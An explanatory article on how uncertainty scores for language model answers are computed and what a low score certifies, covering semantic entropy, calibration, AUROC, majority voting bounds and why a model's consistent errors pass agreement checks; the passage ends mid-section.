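# Consensus and truth in language model uncertainty: what a low uncertainty score certifies

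## What an uncertainty score is

An uncertainty score is a number that a system assigns to a language model's answer, and it should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. Language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader can hardly tell them apart from the text alone. Developers use the scores to decide which answers a system may show on its own and which ones a person should check first. Many methods compute the score by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers agree. If they all agree, the score is low. How strongly a low score supports the truth of an answer depends on why the model repeated itself.

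### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software around the model then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. So for any question the model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and each sampled answer is a draw from that distribution. The modal answer is the most probable one, so it would appear most often over enough samples.

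A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token is "C" with probability 0.6 and "D" with probability 0.4. For any other temperature T above 0, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of "C" rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.98 at 0.1. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy sampling. Ten samples from the same model will probably all read "C" at temperature 0.1, but almost certainly will not at 1. Measured agreement therefore depends on the temperature, and researchers use different ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled at 1 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, while Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled at 0.5 in *Too Consistent to Detect*.

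A language model often gives different texts for the same prompt at temperature 0, though in theory it should give the same one every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on an open model and getting 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in all the runs. Then 992 runs put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight put it in "New York City". The texts differed because the load on the server varied. The number of requests it handles together changes the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers, and the tiny difference in the result occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Both birthplaces are correct, so anyone counting agreement has to account for different texts that give the same answer.

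### Where the number comes from

The most direct source of an uncertainty score is the model's token probabilities. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam with a single letter, and took the probability of that letter as the confidence. If "B" has probability 0.93, the confidence is 0.93 and the uncertainty is 0.07. Longer answers need an adjustment, because a product of many probabilities shrinks with every token. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses one such adjustment, the geometric mean, which gives 0.6 for two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4.

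Token probabilities have two practical drawbacks. First, they are available only if the company that runs the model releases them. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because their makers did not. Second, when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning may contain a line like "the answer should be C". The letter C is then almost certain to follow, however bad the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, so they asked the models how confident they were instead.

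The second source is stated confidence, in words ("fairly sure") or in numbers. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, showed each model its own answer and told it to "rate the uncertainty of the proposed answer" from 0 to 100, although 100 meant definitely certain. Asking for a rating takes little compute and works with any model. But the model generates the rating as text, and it tends to look like the numbers people write. In the medical exam study, the typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model. When Michael and colleagues asked models to predict lifespans, the ones that answer without extended reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases.

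The third source is agreement among repeated answers to the same question. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most frequent answer appears in six of ten samples, so the agreement is 0.6. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but repeated sampling takes time and money. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, found that GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to answer one radiology question and nearly half an hour to answer it twenty times. Free-text answers also have to be grouped by meaning. Semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind, measures how widely the samples spread over these groups. All such scores assume that answers a model repeats are more likely to be correct, which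 *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the "consistency hypothesis".

### Settled, shared and true

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein known as KRAS G12C. Farquhar and colleagues use it to show what agreement can catch. Asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes answers G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, which is a different mutation, although the prompt has not changed by a letter. The G12D answers are confabulations: they are wrong, and they are also arbitrary, since they depend on something as irrelevant as the random seed. If six samples out of ten read G12C and four read G12D, the agreement is 0.6 and a reader has good reason to look the drug up. (The six correct answers carry the same poor score. A model can waver and still be right.)

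A model might instead answer G12D every time, perhaps because the text it learned from mixed up the two mutations. If all twenty samples are G12D, the agreement is 1, the semantic entropy is zero, and the score is identical to that of a model that always answers G12C. This is a consistent error. Under Tan and colleagues' strict definition, a greedy answer counts as one if it is wrong and fifteen further samples all have the same meaning. A model that answers G12D 95% of the time would produce fifteen matching samples on only 46% of attempts, so it seems sensible to also count errors that a model makes nearly every time.

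Farquhar and colleagues do not aim to detect errors that a model makes because it was trained on a common misconception. They argue that these errors have a different cause from made-up answers, and they state that their method "does not guarantee factuality". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a plain-language post from their Oxford research group, OATML, claims only that a low score lets a user be moderately confident that the model has not made a careless error.

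The word "consensus" tends to blur three properties. A model is settled on an answer when nearly all its samples mean the same thing. An answer is shared when different models, doctors or textbooks also give it. It is true if sotorasib really does act on the mutation it names. Twenty samples from one model are draws from one distribution, so their unanimity is direct evidence only that the model is settled, and inferring either of the other properties takes further argument. A second model that learned from the same muddled text could also answer G12D, and the answer would then be settled, shared and false. Experiments usually judge truth by a reference answer, the one a test set treats as correct, so the researchers are still trusting whoever wrote the test.

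### Calibration and ranking

There are two common ways to measure how good an uncertainty score is, and a score can do well on one and badly on the other.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and another 100 at 60%. If it gets 90 of the first group and 60 of the second right, it is perfectly calibrated. If it gets 75 and 45 right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points in both groups. The expected calibration error, which averages these gaps weighted by group size, is then 0.15.

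Michael and colleagues found 88% average confidence against 79% accuracy across eleven models and six sets of questions. These averages combine overconfidence and underconfidence. In their lifespan test, the models had to predict a person's age at death from sex and current age. The models claimed a 34% chance of being within one year of the truth, when the real chance was under 10%, and an 81% chance of being within twenty years, when the real chance was 92%. Boie and colleagues found that calibration also varies by subject, with an average error of 0.04 on questions about skin disease and 0.14 on social and preventive medicine. So a calibration figure measured on one kind of question may not hold for another.

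A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out. A model that is right 79% of the time and gives every answer a score of 79% is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all have the same score.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well an uncertainty score ranks answers. It is the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher score than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.3 and 0.6. Of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, the wrong answer has the higher score in five, all except 0.3 against 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

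If we now divide all five scores by 100, their order doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the system now reports more than 99% confidence in every answer, and two of the five are wrong. Roughly the same thing happened in the medical exam study with Gemma 2-9b, a small open model from Google. Its token probabilities ranked the answers tolerably, with an AUROC of 0.74, but only 78% of the answers whose probability rounded to 100% were correct. The probabilities would have been some help to someone sorting the answers, but would have badly misled anyone who took them as the chance that an answer was correct.

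None of the three sources has the highest AUROC everywhere. On the medical exam, token probability scored higher than stated confidence for every model (0.87 against 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o). Han and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement over twenty samples on 94 radiology cases. Agreement did far better for Gemini 3 Pro, at 0.79 against 0.53 for the confidence stated with the first answer. Stated confidence did slightly better for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.71 against 0.67, though with so few cases that gap could easily be noise.

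### Selective answering

Most deployed scores end up as a threshold. The system answers when the uncertainty is below it, and otherwise abstains, runs a search or passes the case to a person. This is selective answering, and the figures that Bentegeac and colleagues give for GPT-4o show what it buys. The model got 89% of the exam questions right, so out of 1,000 questions it would answer about 890 correctly and 110 wrongly. With the best cut-off on token probability, the system would show some 717 answers, of which about 14 would be wrong. The error rate falls from 11% to 2%, which is a large gain for a number that costs almost nothing to compute. (The researchers picked the cut-off on the same questions they tested it on, which flatters it a little.)

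Of the 283 answers held back, about 187 would have been correct. A stricter threshold would let fewer errors through but withhold more correct answers. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, who is available to check the answers, and how they check them, since people tend to accept what an automated system gives them.

Selective answering needs only the ranking, so a badly calibrated score can still work if someone has measured the error rate among the answers that pass the threshold. That measurement matters because the system decides whether to show an answer from the score alone. When the score measures agreement, the imagined model that answers G12D every time gets the lowest possible uncertainty, so the system will show that answer at any threshold that allows any answers.

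## How agreement among answers is turned into a score

Agreement is easy to count when every answer is a single letter, but harder when answers are sentences. A program that looked for exact matches would find no agreement among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". Semantic entropy avoids this problem by first grouping the answers by meaning. Three researchers from the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues had proposed it a year earlier, and many later scores are variations on it.

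### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues asked a model each question ten times at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. They used these ten answers only to measure uncertainty. They also generated one answer at temperature 0.1 and marked that one right or wrong.

The grouping relies on entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers mean the same if each entails the other. The model judges each answer in the context of the question, because "Paris" entails nothing on its own but means "The capital of France is Paris" as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" A language model makes these judgments (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, because it agreed well with human raters). The program takes the answers in order and compares each one with the first member of every existing group. An answer joins a group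 if entailment holds in both directions, and starts a new group if it matches none. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if they all have different meanings.

The program then estimates a probability p for each group and computes the entropy, summing over all the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

Suppose a model answers a question about sotorasib's target ten times, giving G12C seven times, G12D twice and G12V once. The simplest estimates of p are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, which give H in nats, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so H is about 0.80. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. If all ten answers have the same meaning, p is 1 and H is 0, because log 1 is 0. H is 0 even if all ten answers are wrong, because the formula uses no information about the drug.

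Entropy carries slightly more information than agreement because it also depends on how the minority answers divide. Ten answers split into groups of 7 and 3 have an entropy of 0.61, while ten split into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.94. Agreement is 0.7 in both cases.

### Counting answers or adding up their probabilities

When p is each group's share of the samples, Farquhar and colleagues call the result discrete semantic entropy. It needs only the text of the answers, so they could use it on GPT-4, which did not expose its token probabilities at the time.

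Where those probabilities are available, a program can use them as weights. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) adds up the probabilities of the different texts in each group, then divides by the total over all groups. Suppose the ten samples contain only three different texts, "G12C" with probability 0.5, "KRAS G12C" with 0.3 and "G12D" with 0.1. The G12C group totals 0.8 and the G12D group 0.1. Dividing each by 0.9 gives 0.89 and 0.11, and an entropy of 0.35 nats. The count-based entropy would depend on chance. It would be 0.33 if G12D came up once in the ten samples and 0.50 if it came up twice.

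In practice, Farquhar and colleagues replace each text's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, a length adjustment they concede has little theoretical justification. It may not matter much, since the two estimators did about equally well in their experiments. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) also found that the two estimators track each other closely on average.

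### Longer texts

A paragraph makes many claims, so ten versions of it will hardly ever all mean the same. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't help much, because one version of a biography may continue with the person's family and another with their career. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues therefore scored each claim separately. A language model splits the biography into single claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that it might answer. GPT-4 answers each question three times. The program then computes the semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions.

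For example, the claim might be that a chemist studied in Leeds. One of the questions might be "Where did she study?", and the new answers might be Leeds, Leeds and York. Counting the original claim, there are three answers for Leeds and one for York, which gives an entropy of 0.56. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program sets the uncertainty to its maximum.

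The procedure requires 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims in the experiment. The researchers attribute most of its errors to the questions, which sometimes did not address the point of the claim.

### What the 2024 study found

The main test ran six open models on five sets of questions, for 30 combinations. The sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, school arithmetic and questions from Google searches. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The researchers withheld the background passages that come with some of the questions because the models made too few errors to study when they had the passages.

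| Score | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The probability that the model labels its main answer "True" after reading its other samples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of the answers over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Naive entropy is much the same calculation without grouping answers by meaning, so that grouping probably accounts for most of the gap of 0.1 between it and semantic entropy. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

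Farquhar and colleagues also measured the gain from selective answering by averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers over all possible cut-offs. Semantic entropy again beat the alternatives. On the biographies, it gave the highest accuracy until the system had refused about 20% of the claims, after which P(True) was slightly more accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues argue from these results that confabulations were a main type of error. A trained classifier can in principle learn to spot any kind of mistake, including one the model makes consistently, whereas semantic entropy can only detect answers that vary. Since semantic entropy still did better, a large share of the mistakes must have involved varying answers. The argument is reasonable but indirect. It depends on the classifier working well, and the researchers set aside only 400 examples from each set of questions to train it.

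Farquhar puts the team's caveat about factuality more bluntly in the University of Oxford's *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions.

### When the grouping is wrong

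One of the study's examples shows how grouping can fail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. If six answers out of ten gave the date and four gave the year, the entropy would be 0.67 nats, although all ten are correct. The difference between the answers might matter in a contract dispute but would not in a pub quiz.

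For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. That rule would group the BSkyB answers together, but the result can then depend on the order of the samples. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998", in that order, and the program compares each new answer with the first member of each group. Both dates match "1998", so there is one group and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins its group, but "5 May 1998" contradicts the first date and starts a second group, which raises the entropy to 0.64.

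The strict rule keeps the groups from depending on the order of the answers only if the entailment judgments are reliable. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that errors in those judgments also make the groups depend on the order.

### When several answers are right

Even when answers are grouped perfectly by meaning, high entropy need not indicate error, because answers with different meanings can all be correct. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) gives the example of the question "What is a date?", which could be about a fruit, a day in the calendar or an evening out. A model that gives all three answers has high entropy but has made no mistake. Conversely, in another of the paper's examples, the entropy is low even though the largest group of answers is nonsense.

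To test uncertainty scores, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, rewrote 539 questions so that each had a version with one correct answer and a version with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They rated each score by how much accuracy rose as a system refused the most uncertain answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than refusing at random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, including GPT-4.1, semantic entropy got 0.589 on the questions with one answer and 0.429 on those with several. All sixteen methods did worse on the questions with several answers, and semantic entropy was still the best of them there. Stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262.

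*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that current uncertainty scores do little better than chance on ambiguous questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) found that the error rate on such questions is similar whether semantic entropy is high or low. One of its examples is the question of which rock is most common in the Earth's crust. The answer is granite under the continents and mafic rock under the oceans.

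A system could discount the score for questions known to be ambiguous, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues improved error prediction this way. But entropy alone barely distinguishes ambiguous questions from hard ones. On one set of questions, it separated ambiguous from unambiguous ones with an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for classifiers that use the model's internal state.

Ilia and Aziz drop the grouping. They ask a judge, usually another language model, whether each sampled answer is acceptable, and use the share judged acceptable as the confidence score. This method beat semantic entropy on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, though the models that generated the answers were old and fairly weak. It also changes what the score measures, because the score now depends on the judge's knowledge.

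### Temperature and the number of samples

Entropy, like agreement, depends on the sampling temperature. In the earlier example, where "C" has probability 0.6 and "D" has 0.4, entropy is 0.67 nats at temperature 1, 0.62 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.1. A threshold that works at one temperature can therefore be badly wrong at another.

The sampling temperature also changes how the score ranks answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling details, but Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) did, in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. With a small Qwen model on trivia questions, the AUROC of count-based semantic entropy was 0.755 at temperature 1, 0.833 at 0.5, and 0.849 at a temperature they had fitted on questions with known answers.

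*Inv-Entropy* (2025) reports the opposite trend. In one of its tests, the performance of semantic entropy rose from 0.548 at temperature 0.3 to 0.773 at 1.4. Raising the temperature probably has two competing effects. Fewer questions get a score of exactly zero, so the score can rank more of them against each other, but the model also produces unlikely answers to questions that it would normally get right. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the model and the questions, so there is no temperature to recommend in general. A low temperature does risk making more wrong answers look certain, as *HACK* (2025) found when it compared Mistral models at 0.5 and 1.

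The number of samples matters because a small sample can miss rare answers. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its true entropy is 0.33 nats. Ten samples will miss the rarer answer 35% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Averaged over many questions, the count-based estimate is too low, which McCabe and colleagues confirmed by comparing small samples with estimates from 100 answers. McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, so no correction removes the error completely.

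This bias may do little harm when answers are being ranked. When Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25, AUROC hardly changed. Calibration improved with more samples, but the gains began to level off after about ten.

### Later estimators

Much of the work since 2024 has tried to get a better estimate from the same samples, or an equally good one from fewer. McCabe and colleagues borrowed a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey missed. The method uses the share of answers whose meaning appears only once to estimate the probability that the next answer will have a new meaning. In the example with groups of 7, 2 and 1, that share is 0.1. The method scales the three groups' probabilities down to 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09, then gives extra weight to rare groups because a sample could easily have missed them. This raises the entropy from 0.80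 to 1.00.

Their version of this correction came closer to the 100-sample estimate than the plain count did for every model and question set they tried. But a more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily detect errors better. Two simple estimates of how many different meanings the model could produce detected wrong answers better than any of the entropy estimates.

Ciosek and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed. Their method starts with a prior over how the model's answers might be distributed and updates it after each sample. It also uses the token probabilities to set a lower bound on each group's probability. If the texts seen so far in a group have a total probability of 0.8, the group's probability must be at least 0.8. Sampling stops once the entropy estimate is precise enough, so easy questions use fewer samples than hard ones. On average, the method needed 59% as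 many samples as the original to reach the same AUROC. For Llama 2 on trivia questions, its AUROC with two samples (0.737) was about the same as the count-based estimate's with five (0.734).

Li and Du replace the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity. They give each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, based on entailment and on how close the sentences are in a numerical representation of meaning. An answer can then belong partly to several groups, so "1998" can partly match "1 October 1998". They also replace the usual entropy with Rényi entropy, which adds a useful setting for how much rare meanings count, though someone has to choose its value. At order 2, for instance, groups of 7, 2 and 1 answers have a Rényi entropy of 0.62 instead of 0.80.

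Most of these changes make little difference when all ten answers are identical. The ecological correction leaves the entropy at zero because no meaning appears only once. CoCoA, a 2025 score that Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe, multiplies a measure based on the main answer's probability by that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples, which is also zero here. Semantic Energy, also from 2025, is designed so that two sets of ten identical answers can get different scores. It uses the raw numbers that the model computes before turning them into probabilities, but those numbers still come from the same model as the answers. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues more generally that most current methods measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other and cannot detect whether they are correct.

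## What agreement among samples proves, and the step it leaves out

Sampling a model many times proves which answer it gives most often. The proof needs only basic probability and works even if nobody knows the correct answer. Concluding that this answer is probably correct takes a further step, which requires numbers we can't get from the samples.

### Voting finds the modal answer

A majority vote picks the answer that appears most often among n samples, even if it appears in fewer than half of them. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) shows that, as n grows, the winner converges on the modal answer, the one the model is most likely to give. The result assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution, given the prompt, and that one answer is more probable than any other.

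The speed depends on the margin δ, which is the probability of the modal answer minus that of the runner-up. With k possible answers, the chance that the vote picks anything other than the modal answer is at most

(k − 1) · e^(−nδ²/2)

The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. With three possible answers, 21 samples bring it below 5% if the modal answer leads by 0.6. A lead of 0.2 takes 185 samples, and a lead of 0.02 takes more than 18,000, because halving the lead quadruples the number needed. The bound is conservative, so a vote will usually need fewer samples than this.

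In practice, nobody knows the margin in advance, or even the full list of possible answers. A program might therefore check the tally after every sample and stop once one answer seems far enough ahead. But each check adds another chance of stopping on a lucky streak. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stopping rule whose limit on the error rate holds no matter when sampling stops. The user names a candidate answer before sampling starts. The rule certifies it as the modal answer once it is clearly ahead of the strongest rival seen so far and more probable than any unseen answer could be.

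Ota and colleagues tested the rule on clinical cases from an emergency room. With Qwen3-30B, an open model, it certified an answer at least 98% of the time, after about twelve samples on average, which is few enough to be practical. But they describe the guarantee as "distinct from answer correctness". That difference matters in an emergency room, because the rule certifies only that an answer is the one Qwen usually gives about the patient, and that answer may be wrong.

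### When the modal answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.55, the right answer with probability 0.35, and other answers with a total probability of 0.10. If ties are split evenly, the vote goes as follows.

| Samples | Wrong answer wins | Right answer wins | Upper bound on the right answer's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 35% | 98% |
| 25 | 86% | 14% | 61% |
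| 100 | 98% | 2% | 14% |

The last column comes from a result in Li and Long (2026), *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*. If a wrong answer leads the right one by γ, the right answer wins a vote over n samples with probability at most e^(−nγ²/2). This is the same exponential law as before, but here it limits the chance that the vote is correct, so more samples make the error more stable.

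If we swapped the two probabilities, so that the right answer had 0.55, the percentages would stay the same but their labels would change. A program given the tally without the labels can't distinguish the two cases.

Drawing more samples only makes us surer which answer the model gives most often. It doesn't raise the agreement score. About 55 of the 100 samples will give the wrong answer, so agreement stays near 0.55, and a strict threshold would withhold the answer. "The winner of a 100-sample vote" can therefore sound much more reassuring than it should, while the agreement score at least shows that the samples are divided.

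On hard questions, it is not rare for the most common answer to be wrong. Li and Long sampled GPT-4.1 mini nine times on each of 500 competition mathematics problems, and a wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28% of them. In most of those cases, none of the nine samples was right, so no voting rule could have selected the right answer.

If the right answer appears among the samples, weighting the votes can change which answer wins. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had models rate their own answers and gave higher-rated answers more weight. If right answers had twice the weight of wrong ones in the example above, the right answer would have 0.70 against 0.55, and the vote would converge on it instead.

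Real self-ratings are much weaker than that. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the best rating method in the study scored the right one higher 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ten weighted votes were about as accurate as 19 ordinary ones. But compared with ten ordinary votes, weighting improved accuracy by only about 1%, so it seems to have corrected few of the votes that came out wrong.

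### What ten identical answers rule out

Small samples can miss rare answers, as we saw with entropy, so ten identical answers don't show that a model would always give the same one. They do put an upper limit on how often it is likely to give a different one.

If a model gives something other than its usual answer with probability u, the chance that ten samples all give the usual answer is (1 − u)^10, which is about 5% when u is 0.26. So at 95% confidence, ten identical answers are compatible with a model that answers differently up to 26% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions with that 26% rate, about 50 would still show perfect agreement over ten samples.

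Twenty identical answers lower the limit to 14%, and a hundred lower it to 3%. To show that the model answers otherwise less than 1% of the time, we would need 299 identical answers in a row. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of samples.)

These limits assume that the number of samples was fixed beforehand. A rule that may stop at any point needs looser limits. With an overall error rate of 5%, the formula that Ota and colleagues use for unseen answers rules out only those with a probability above about 40% after ten samples.

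Ten identical answers are still plenty to identify the most probable answer, since if one answer has a probability of at least 0.74, no other answer can have a probability above 0.26.

### The missing step

To get from agreement to correctness we need Bayes' rule and three numbers, all of which describe a set of questions. Let a be the model's accuracy on the set. Let s be the share of its correct answers that come with agreement, by whatever threshold the system uses, and f the share of its wrong answers that do. Then

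P(correct | agree) = a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·f)

Suppose a is 0.8, s is 0.9 and f is 0.4. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 800 right, and its samples agree on 720 of those. It gets 200 wrong, and its samples agree on 80 of those. The samples therefore agree on 800 answers in total, of which 720, or 90%, are correct. The other 10% is the high-agreement error rate, the share of answers above the threshold that are wrong.

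If the same model answers 1,000 harder questions with an accuracy of 0.5, and s and f don't change, it gets 500 right, 450 of them with agreement, and 500 wrong, 200 of them with agreement. Only 450 of the 650 agreed answers, or 69%, are correct. The system would give an agreed answer from either set the same low uncertainty score, but the chance that the answer is wrong rises from 10% to 31% on the harder set.

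The formula is easier to follow with odds. Agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by s/f, which is 2.25 here. The odds rise from 4:1 to 9:1 on the first set, and from 1:1 to 2.25:1 on the second. At an accuracy of 0.95, 98% of the agreed answers would be correct. At an accuracy of 0.2, only 36% would be correct, so most of the agreed answers would be wrong.

In practice, s and f would probably change too, since hard questions may attract different kinds of mistakes. Whoever deploys the system can learn the three numbers only by checking answers against known correct ones, on questions like those its users will ask; drawing more samples of the same question would not reveal them.

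Taking more samples helps a little by making the agreement test stricter, but only up to a limit. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions once each, getting 800 right and 200 wrong. It would repeat 700 of the right answers every time, along with 60 of the wrong ones, which are consistent errors. It would repeat each of the other 240 answers only 70% of the time. The system samples each question again and accepts an answer only if all the new samples match it.

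| New samples per question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 734 | 108 | 87.2% |
| 10 | 703 | 64 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 700 | 60 | 92.1% |

The first ten samples remove nearly all of the errors that vary, and the next ninety remove about four more. The 60 consistent errors pass every time, so in this example no amount of sampling raises the accuracy of the accepted answers above 92.1%.

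### Why ten samples are not ten witnesses

Consensus is persuasive because of cases where the people who agree have separate grounds for what they say. Suppose ten strangers answer a yes-or-no question without talking to each other or relying on the same source, and each is right 80% of the time. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand and all ten say "yes", the odds in favour of "yes" are 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one.

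Another model might always be right on 80% of such questions and always wrong on the other 20%. Each of its samples is also right 80% of the time, but after the first sample, the next nine add no information, so the odds that the answer is right stay at 4 to 1.

The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about such votes in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem assumes competence, meaning each voter is right with a probability above one half, and independence, meaning one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, a bigger group does worse, and the best jury is a single person.

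The imaginary model breaks Condorcet's conditions, but which one it breaks depends on whether we consider a single question or the whole set. On any single question, its samples are independent draws, as the convergence proof requires, but on one question in five they have no competence. Across the whole set, their average competence is 80%, but they are not independent, because they are all right or all wrong together. Both failures arise because the samples share one set of weights, learned from one body of text, so whatever misled the model on the first sample is still there on the tenth.

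Real models fall somewhere between the strangers and the imaginary model. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on the same 500 competition problems. A single answer was right 47% of the time. A vote over ten samples was right on 62% of the problems. A vote over a hundred was also right on 62%, so the extra samples removed almost no further errors.

Voting helped even though a single answer was right less than half the time, because with more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority. It only has to get more votes than each wrong answer. How well voting works therefore depends on how much the wrong answers agree. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 stored answers, eight of them correct, from which a program draws nine at random and takes a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong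 answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

Human voters don't meet the independence condition either. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and reject the conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They instead prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". That description also fits the samples in the ceiling example, where a hundred did better than three but could not get past 92.1%.

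Wittgenstein illustrates the general problem in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagines someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks it by picturing the timetable. If nothing can test the picture, it can't confirm the memory. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* presents the remark alongside the principle that justification appeals to something independent.

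A second copy of the same newspaper can reveal a printing error, such as a smudge that made a 3 look like an 8, but it will repeat any mistake the reporter made. Repeated sampling has much the same strengths and weaknesses. To catch a mistake that the model learned, we need a source that might not share it, such as a reference work or perhaps another model.

### Why agreement still counts as evidence

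The newspaper comparison understates how much evidence agreement among a language model's samples can provide. All copies of a newspaper match whether the story is true or false, so s and f are both 1, their ratio is 1, and buying another copy doesn't change the odds that the story is true. But a model's samples often differ, and they tend to differ more when the model is wrong.

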